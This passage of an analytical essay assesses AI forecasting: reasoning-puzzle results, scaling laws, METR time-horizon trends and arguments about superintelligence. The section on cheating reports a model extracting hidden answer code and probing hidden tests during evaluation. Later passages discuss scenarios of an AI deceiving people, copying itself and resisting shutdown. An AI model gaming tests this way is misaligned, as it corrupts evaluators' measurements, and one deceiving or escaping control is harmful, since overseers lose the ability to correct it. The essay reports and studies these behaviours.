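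In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each response short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, then restarted the model from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

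River Crossing came out very differently. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other 99 across a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings of the same simple kind. Still, it shows that a model can get a long answer right. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. When the Apple team revised its paper, it relied instead on the small puzzles that use a boat for two, arguing that its conclusion still stood because the models mostly failed from three pairs upward. Gemini, which was available within weeks of the paper, had little difficulty with those puzzles.

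### Small mistakes and newer models

One explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results is that the models use the right method but occasionally slip. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, as the Apple team had reported. The decline also followed the curve predicted by the paper's formula for how small random errors accumulate, which the paper takes as evidence that reasoning had not failed. The fit shows that small errors could produce the collapse, but other causes might produce a similar curve.

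A constant error rate per move cannot by itself explain the failures. If Claude solved 98 percent of the five-disk puzzles and was equally likely to slip at every move, it would solve about 85 percent of the eight-disk ones (0.98 raised to the power 255/31). But Claude's workings for eight disks contained almost no correct solutions. Either slips become more frequent as the puzzle grows, or something else goes wrong as well. The Apple team ruled out one possible source of slips, the element of chance in how models normally choose each token. When the team made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before.

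Later models can solve larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. On puzzles with many constraints or steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically began to fail between levels 1 and 3, while GPT-5 Pro kept solving them up to level 5 or 6 on most tasks. The limit evidently depends on the model, so the eight-disk collapse of 2025 was not a fixed limit for language models in general.

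Every model may still have a limit when it works without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used a different problem, whose depth (roughly, how many steps have to go right in a row) the researchers could set. At a depth of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol got ten out of ten right and Claude Opus 4.8 got six. At 127, each got three out of 100, and at 255, GPT-5.6 Sol got one and Claude Opus 4.8 got none. With software tools, the models solved all the shallow problems, and accuracy on one set of 50 very deep problems was 88 percent. For someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long calculation, whether it has tools matters far more than whether its working counts as reasoning.

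Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should call the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer "thinking". They believe the word misleads users into trusting a model whose steps look sensible, and misleads researchers into reading the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. Writing the steps often improves the answer, but a model can write faulty steps and still answer correctly, so they are weak evidence of how it got there.

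The objection applies to the Apple paper too, despite its title. Shojaee and colleagues measured "reasoning effort" by counting the tokens in a model's working, and wrote of "overthinking" when a model kept exploring wrong solutions after finding the right one. A person who puts less effort into a hard puzzle may be tired or discouraged, but a model's working may be shorter for a different reason, and the token count alone doesn't show why.

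### The same words in the mouths of sceptics

Critics asked why the Apple team had not let the models use tools. Shojaee and colleagues answered that tools raise a model's scores but do "not improve their reasoning", and that researchers must separate the use of tools from "genuine understanding". They compared the models to a student who objects to a mathematics exam because software could do the integrals. The comparison justifies testing models without tools, since an examiner who wants to know if students can integrate by hand must take the software away. But the examiner can say exactly what a student has to do to pass, whereas the Apple team named no result that would count as genuine understanding. Without one, nobody can test a denial that a model has genuine understanding, or an advertisement's claim that it does.

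Brooks's writing has the same weakness in places. When he wrote in 2023 that GPT models could not reason, he did not say which kinds of inference he meant, and GPT-4 plainly could make some. His use of "competence" is also open-ended, because after each success a sceptic can point to another related task the machine still cannot do. "AGI" causes even more trouble, because Brooks reserves it for machines that operate like living beings, while many others use it for software that can do most office work as well as people can. Two people could therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

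The usual remedy is to replace the word with a task that someone can measure. Brooks did this well with his Frisbee questions and his one-page program, which were specific enough for later systems to prove them out of date. His remarks on what machines "have no idea" about are much harder to check. The definition of "potemkin understanding" at least specifies which answers would reveal it. The same care helps with predictions, because the meaning of a word such as "driverless" can change before the predicted date.

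The remedy has drawbacks, though. Mitchell's benchmarks were measurable tasks, and people still took the scores to mean whatever the names suggested. A useful description therefore has to specify the conditions, such as the time, tools and examples available, as well as the other tasks on which the result is supposed to predict performance. Minsky's caution about strict definitions also applies. If researchers had decided in 2017 that "learning" required a change to the numbers inside a network, they would have had to say that GPT-4 learned nothing from its sixteen sums in base 9.

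People who worry about superintelligence can reply that their argument does not depend on the disputed words. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a machine can be intelligent without being conscious or understanding anything in the human sense. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without knowing that it was playing chess. The definition does not show that a machine with such wide-ranging ability is possible or near, and anyone who predicts one must still justify generalizing from a few tasks to a wide range of them. But a critic who objects only to words like "think" and "want" has not answered the argument. Brooks did not list misaligned values among the predictions that suitcase words distort most, and he criticized predictions about misaligned values for other errors.

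## Extrapolating exponentials

A forecaster who replaces a vague word such as "reasoning" with a measurable task still has to judge how fast the scores will rise. Brooks thought that many people judge this badly because they learned from Moore's law to expect steady doubling elsewhere, a habit he calls "exponentialism". In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore used four data points to predict that the number of components on a microchip would double every year for the next ten years. The doubling went on for fifty years, though the time each one took grew from one year to more than two.

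Brooks explains that chips could keep improving exponentially because a circuit only has to register whether a charge is present. Engineers can keep halving the number of electrons, and the circuit will still give the right answer, until so few remain that quantum effects interfere. Machines that move heavy things have much less room to improve. In a later interview, Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks guessed that engineers might double the efficiency of robots that lift objects but could not keep doubling it, so he does not expect the robots' price to fall exponentially.

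### Three ways a doubling can end

Brooks gives three reasons why an apparent exponential can fail:

- The process reaches a physical limit, as chips do when too few electrons are left.
- Customers have enough of the product, so nobody has a financial reason to continue.
- The growth was never exponential in the first place.

A social network, for example, can keep doubling its membership for years, but it will eventually run out of people to add. Growth that starts like an exponential and then levels off follows an S-curve.

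Brooks's main example is the iPod. When he ran CSAIL and had to raise money for over 90 research groups, he showed sponsors how much storage an iPod costing about $400 had each year. He then asked what people would do with all that memory in their pockets. The essay and the magazine version give the same five capacities but date the early models differently.

| Storage (gigabytes) | Year in the blog essay | Year in the magazine |
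|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2003 | 2002 |
| 20 | 2004 | 2003 |
| 40 | 2005 | 2004 |
| 80 | 2006 | 2006 |
| 160 | 2007 | 2007 |

By the dates on Brooks's blog, iPod storage doubled every year. Ten more doublings would have produced an iPod with 163,840 gigabytes in 2017, which Brooks rounds to 160,000. The best iPhone of that year had 256 gigabytes, 1/640 as much. The dates in MIT Technology Review spread the four doublings over five years. At that pace a 2017 iPod would have had about 41,000 gigabytes, which is still far too high, but the magazine kept the figure of 160,000.

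Brooks's explanation is that 160 gigabytes was enough for any reasonable person's music. That was probably not the only cause, since the 2007 iPod stored music on a hard disk and the phone used flash memory, which cost more per gigabyte. Still, the example shows that a perfect fit to past data can be weak evidence that a trend will continue. Moore had four points on his curve, compared with Brooks's five, yet his trend lasted half a century. To predict whether a trend will last, a forecaster needs to know what is driving the growth and what could stop it.

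### Deep learning and the scaling laws

Brooks put AI under the third reason. Deep learning had suddenly improved many AI systems, and people seemed to expect further improvements of the same size at regular intervals. But its success had taken thirty years, and nobody had predicted it. Brooks called it "an isolated event" and wrote that others might follow, but that there was no "law" about how often, and no physical process like the shrinking of components to drive them.

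Less than three years later, researchers found something that at least resembled a law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well language models predict text as developers make them larger and train them for longer. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it a probability of one in four has an error of 1.39 on that token, and a model that was certain of it has an error of zero. The average error, *L*, fell with the computing power used for training, *C*, along a curve known as a power law:

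*L* ≈ (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

*C*₀ is a constant, and the formula assumes that developers divide the computing power sensibly between a larger model and more text. Because the exponent is small, ten times the computing power lowers the error by only about 11 percent. Lowering it by another 11 percent takes ten times more again, and halving the error takes about a million times the original amount (2 to the power of 20). A developer who adds the same amount of computing power every year will therefore see shrinking gains, and has to keep multiplying it to improve at a steady rate.

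Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training over 400 models, they concluded that developers had been making models too large and giving them too little text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat the company's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same computing power. Their formula was

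*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the size of the model and *D* the number of tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The 1.69 stays, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Prediction error therefore has a floor of the kind Brooks described, although a model near the floor could still be learning useful things.

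Brooks was right that no law predicts breakthroughs, and the scaling laws don't either. They are curves fitted to experiments, and the first version needed correcting after little more than two years. They predict a model's average error on text, but not when it will be able to repair a program. But Brooks used the lack of a law to argue against expecting regular improvement, and developers then got regular improvement for as long as they kept multiplying the computing power. His doubt applies better to the inputs, which can run into any of his three limits.

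### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Forecasters wanted a trend in something more useful than prediction error. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times as an agent, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

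*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

The probability of success, *p*, depends on the time the task takes a person, *t*. METR fits *h* and *β* separately to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The number *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.6, the model should have about a 75 percent chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 25 percent chance on a six-hour one.

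The horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

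METR's first published trend, from March 2025, showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR has not fitted an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR's measurements are compatible with Brooks's warning that growth may level off, but they cannot show when it will.

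### Testing an extrapolation

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. In January 2026 METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes. The table shows the horizon a forecaster would have predicted for Claude Opus 4.6 by assuming that horizons would keep doubling at a constant rate.

| Assumed doubling time | 50% horizon on 5 February 2026 |
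|---|---|
| 207 days, close to the seven months METR first published | About 190 minutes |
| 89 days, METR's later estimate for models since 2024 | About 900 minutes |
| METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes |

The measured increase equals one doubling every 97 days. The faster rate came much closer, but it was hardly a forecast, because METR published it a week before Opus 4.6 came out and had calculated it partly from models released during the year in question. The seven-month rate is a fairer test because METR published it within weeks of the starting date. Extrapolating it gives little more than a quarter of the measured horizon. Brooks warned that people who extrapolate exponentials expect too much, but anyone who relied on this rate in March 2025 underestimated the increase.

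METR also revised its method between the two measurements. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, so growth looked faster. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. On 3 March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow and inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20 percent. The 719-minute figure includes this correction, but the 60-minute figure does not. Without the correction, Opus 4.6 could have scored as high as 900 minutes.

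The measurements are too imprecise for small differences to matter. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval includes the estimate for Opus 4.6. The twelvefold increase since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to attribute to chance.

A METR staff member forecast AI's software abilities when Opus 4.5 held the record. A month later, the same person wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". If the trend from 2019 to 2025 had continued, the longest horizon would have been somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

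### Reliability and missing tasks

A 50 percent success rate is too low for much real work. METR's published adjustments imply that Opus 4.6's horizon at 80 percent success was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, the stricter standard delays the trend without changing its slope. At one doubling every 97 days, the delay would be between ten and eleven months, because growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings.

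Some jobs need 98 percent reliability or more, but METR has no measurements at that level. In a post on the limits of time horizons, one of the method's main designers at METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require around 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2 percent were impossible, no model could score above 98 percent and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, but that is also an extrapolation.

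Long tasks are scarce too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range in which METR was measuring progress in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could train its models for them, even by accident. The larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

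The fitted curve can also behave strangely when so few long tasks constrain it. METR tried counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record, but its 50 percent horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the horizon estimate further, and METR thinks correcting for them might lower it by 25 to 40 percent.

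METR argues that the long-run slope can be roughly right even if individual estimates are far off. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is six hours instead of twelve, METR's estimate is off by one doubling, in a long series of doublings that began with horizons of a few seconds. This argument is a good defence of the claim that growth has been fast since 2019, but a weaker defence of the claim that growth sped up in 2025. The second claim depends on the longest tasks, and a consistent error in their estimated lengths would distort the recent slope.

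The trend also starts from very different levels in different kinds of work, so a doubling time measured on software is of little use to someone building robots. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which puts that work five to seven doublings behind software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In the Newsweek interview, Brooks said that most industrial robots still use the simple grippers of fifty years ago.

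### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these cheating attempts.

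| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may be sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, nobody can then use the result to test whether the trend is continuing.

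### Exponential on which scale?

Doubling an iPod's storage let it hold twice as many songs, but doubling a time horizon has a less definite meaning. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed that easier range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the fast growth in those years may come from the choice of unit. The increase from 60 minutes to 719 is entirely above that range.

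The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 it has risen roughly linearly rather than exponentially, by about 14 points a year. Over much of that time METR's horizons were doubling nearly four times a year, so one doubling corresponds to somewhat under four points on the index. METR's trend is also a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

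Whether AI progress is "exponential" therefore depends on the scale, and Brooks was right to be suspicious of the word. People who hear that ability is doubling every three months may imagine something much more explosive than those who hear that it is rising by 14 points a year. But two years of straight-line growth on the index is not an isolated event either. Such steady growth is a third possibility besides exponential growth and unpredictable jumps, which Brooks's essay seems to treat as the only two.

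### The newest figures

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and studied its training, computing power and unreleased models. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the acceleration. They roughly estimated that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research accounted for 80 percent of it.

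If AI speeds up AI research, each advance could make the next one faster, and Brooks's complaint that no process drives AI forward would be much weaker. But outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the data that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. METR also acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

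In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the report convincing but concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That would be close to Brooks's isolated event. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out this reading because they continue the faster trend, but outsiders know least about those models.

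*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's results for public models on a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did much worse when the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

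In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes a similar objection using OpenAI's and Google's records of work inside the companies. He writes that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The length of task it could complete 80 percent of the time in OpenAI's internal work, he adds, also grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks, which explains why the tasks are shorter but not why their length grew more slowly. Four months is a short time to base a trend on, but if the slower rate holds up over a longer period, forecasters will need one trend for tasks that a computer can mark and another for the rest.

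### Which limit could bind next

Brooks told Newsweek that exponentials "can't operate forever because you'd eat up the universe ultimately". The limits that matter to a forecaster come much sooner. If a developer triples the computing power for its largest model every year, while the cost of each calculation halves every two years, the total cost slightly more than doubles each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $43 billion in five years and $1.8 trillion in ten.

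The same arithmetic applies to electricity if the energy needed for each calculation also halves every two years. A run that needs 1 gigawatt would be followed by one that needs 43 gigawatts, nearly a tenth of average American electricity use. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so shortages could slow growth well before chips reach their physical limits.

Text becomes scarce more slowly than money does. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, the amount of text should rise with the square root of computing power, so a thousandfold increase in computing power requires about 32 times as much text. Starting from Chinchilla, that would be 44 trillion tokens. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This needs less human writing, but it works best where a computer can check the answer, as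 in mathematics and programming. Success in choosing a research direction is hard to define and slow to confirm. A shortage of good training signals may therefore hold back some abilities while others keep improving, which would fit METR's November results.

Brooks's second limit, saturated demand, is harder to apply to AI than to the iPod. A music library has a natural size, but it is not obvious when people would have all the competent work they want from AI. Growth can still slow before then if customers value the next improvement at less than it costs, and each improvement of the same size costs several times as much as the last. Cost therefore looks like the limit most likely to slow growth first, because money can relieve shortages of power and chips for a while, but only if investors still expect customers to pay.

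METR was more optimistic about the near term. It saw no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next twelve months. It also said its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident in the conclusion.

If growth in the inputs slows, the scaling laws suggest that progress would taper off more gradually than the growth in the iPod's storage did. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a developer that could only triple its computing power in the time it once took to multiply it by ten would still lower the prediction error by about 5 percent, instead of 11.

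## Imagining magic

Trends in measured ability help forecasters somewhat in predicting next year's systems, but much less in predicting a machine far more advanced than any that exists. Brooks thinks people often imagine such a machine as magic, a technology with no known limits.

### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks took the idea from Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer who worked out in 1945 how satellites could relay radio around the world. The third of the three "laws" Clarke later formulated is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

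Brooks imagines a time machine that brings Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the present-day chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, a building he knew. Someone hands him an iPhone. It plays a film of the English countryside and some familiar church music, then displays his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had split sunlight with a prism and invented calculus, but Brooks thinks he could not explain even roughly how the phone worked, and so would not know its limits. He knew nothing of electricity or batteries, so he might expect the phone to work for ever, as a prism does. Because the phone makes light without fire, he might also wonder if it could turn lead into gold.

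The blog version also asks whether Newton would guess that he could use the phone to talk to people anywhere in the world. Presumably he would not, so he would underestimate the phone in that respect. MIT Technology Review moved the phone call to the list of things Newton is shown, so his only remaining mistakes overestimate the phone. The original example supports a broader conclusion than Brooks draws, which is that people can either overestimate or underestimate a device they do not understand.

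Brooks then argues that once a technology is this far from what people understand, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable", meaning that no possible observation would show it to be wrong. When he debates whether to fear general AI, people tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be. He answers that this is not an argument. He is right, because the remark gives no reason to believe that general AI will be so powerful, and it could be made in reply to any objection.

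But his general claim does not follow from the example. If Newton predicts that the phone will run forever, he will learn within a day or two that he is wrong. He can test his guesses on the phone without understanding it. Nobody has a superintelligent machine to test, but people can still make falsifiable claims about future machines if they say what will happen and by when. "By 2035 a machine will run this factory at a lower cost than its present managers" is such a claim, even if nobody yet knows how to build the machine. A claim becomes unfalsifiable when the person making it will not name a date or anything the machine could not do.

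### Clarke's first law

According to Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says something is impossible. Brooks, who was 62, was wary of the second half because he was more conservative than others about how quickly AI would advance. But he thought general AI was possible in principle, and on that point the first half supports both him and the people he was criticising.

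The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, is one of those people. *Book Review* (2020), a blog post about his book on the dangers of AI, applied the first half of Clarke's law to him, partly as a joke. Russell was only 58, but he was distinguished, and he said that superintelligent AI was possible.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives a historical example that fits the second half. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning and then, on a walk, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron sets off a reaction that releases more neutrons. Russell concludes that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy.

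He exaggerates when he says that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in under 24 hours. Szilard did not yet know of an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942. People also retell the story because Rutherford was wrong, but other dismissals have proved correct. The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would examine no more perpetual motion machines, and no one has built a working one since.

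The history of atomic energy shows that an unfalsifiable claim can be true. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, when nobody knew how to make them. By Brooks's standard he was imagining magic, but he was right about the bombs. Szilard's idea was more useful because he proposed a mechanism, which physicists could check by looking for an element that released enough neutrons.

### Unknown limits and no limits

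"Nothing in the Universe is without limit," Brooks writes, and he includes magical future AI. Few people who worry about superintelligence would disagree. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* lists a similar argument among those that "hardly merit refutation", namely that fears of superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity can be infinite. A limit is reassuring only if it is low enough. Human intelligence has limits too, and chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do, but Russell points out that chimpanzees still survive only because people allow it.

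Not knowing a machine's limits is therefore very different from believing it has none. Most of the common claims about superintelligence require only that the limits be high enough, but a few require something close to magic.

| Claim about a future machine | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It will do most intellectual work better than people | Its limits are somewhat above human ability |
| People will not be able to switch it off | It plans better than the people guarding it and has some means of acting on its plans |
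| It will improve itself until it is far beyond people | Each improvement makes the next one easy enough, for long enough |
| No precaution could ever stop it | Its advantage outweighs every safeguard, including those nobody has invented yet |
| It can work out almost anything from very little evidence | Thought can extract information that the evidence barely contains |

A discussion on Understanding AI includes an example of the last claim. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, wrote that such an AI connected to a webcam could come up with general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. He meant that relativity would be among the theories it was considering, not that it would be sure relativity was right. It could hardly be sure, because near the Earth's surface relativity changes the apple's motion by roughly one part in a billion,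 and a webcam picture is only about a thousand pixels across. The machine would need better measurements to choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's, just as physicists did.

A small qualification can keep a bold claim from being magical. Russell describes a 2013 talk in which he said that superintelligent AI would help people achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, "if those were indeed possible". Physicists have good reason to think that faster-than-light travel is impossible, so without the qualification Russell would have been crediting intelligence with the power to change the laws of physics.

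If nobody knows a machine's limits, nobody can be confident that it will be harmless. Brooks writes that the properties of general AI are "completely unknown", but in the same essay he states what a machine able to subvert society would understand and in what order ill-tempered machines would appear. He may be right about both, but he cannot reject his opponents' claims on the ground that nobody knows anything about such machines and then make confident claims of his own.

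### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the complaint that they cannot say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Someone who plays against the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict all the program's moves could play as well as it does. They argue that the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is predictable in the same way. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about that outcome, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day in 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for the research institute he co-founded, "death with dignity".

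Chess ratings show how precise such a prediction can be. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts DeepMind's AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at about 2,500. By the formula, AlphaZero should take 99.7 percent of the points. A few wins for the grandmaster would cast serious doubt on that prediction, so it is falsifiable, although nobody can list AlphaZero's moves in advance. This is a good answer to Brooks's claim that people can say nothing testable about abilities whose limits they do not know.

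The stronger player also doesn't have to be perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, recommends a line as winning when it leads only to a draw. Stockfish still easily beats any human opponent. AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

But both players in a chess match start with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that each missing pawn lowers a player's rating by about 200 points. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns, so without one AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1,700, and the grandmaster should win almost every game. A missing rook, counted as five pawns, would make the match even. These figures are crude, because a handicap helps less when the opponent cannot exploit it. In *When do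 "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal recalls losing many childhood games against their father even though he gave up his queen.

In a conflict with a new superintelligence, people would start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a machine could acquire resources by earning money, deceiving people or copying itself to other computers, and that companies already give AI agents access to a great deal. People may also fail to notice that a conflict has begun. These are serious replies, but the outcome would then depend on how fast the machine can gather resources and whether anyone notices, and chess results don't help us predict either.

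Their book also tells a story in which a superintelligence brings humanity down. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts how it releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for the cures. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible scenario, not a forecast, which is reasonable because nobody should expect to guess the exact route. But if a biologist shows that no such virus could work, the two can reply that a cleverer machine would find another way, and they can say the same about the next scenario. A chess expert can give this kind of answer because strong programs have beaten people in thousands of games. No superintelligence has such a record, so Brooks's complaint is justified here. To answer it, believers would have to say which resources the machine would need, how quickly it would need them,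 and which safeguards would be enough to stop it.

### Limits that more intelligence would not remove

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people have gained power mainly through technology rather than better brains. They also doubt that many real tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave machines plenty of room to do better. They expect AI to forecast events such as elections little better than trained people do, because much of the remaining error comes from chance.

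Some error of that kind must exist. If one candidate has a true 60 percent chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who names the favourite will be wrong 40 percent of the time. In other cases the future is not random, but small errors in measuring the present grow too fast. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring conditions a thousand times more accurately lets a forecaster predict only about 20 days further ahead, and measuring them a million times more accurately adds about 40 days. Narayanan and Kapoor can only estimate whether people are already close to such limits, but researchers can test their estimate by having people and machines forecast the same events.

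A machine may not need to predict something to control it. In the Understanding AI discussion, one participant gives the example of a tokamak, a device that holds extremely hot gas in a magnetic field for nuclear fusion. The gas is so chaotic that without control it would escape within milliseconds. The control systems are fairly simple, but they react fast enough to correct each disturbance while it is small. Similarly, a machine that could not forecast an election might still influence it by responding to each day's news faster than anyone else. But it would need a way to act on the world. A tokamak's control system has one only because engineers connected it to powerful magnets.

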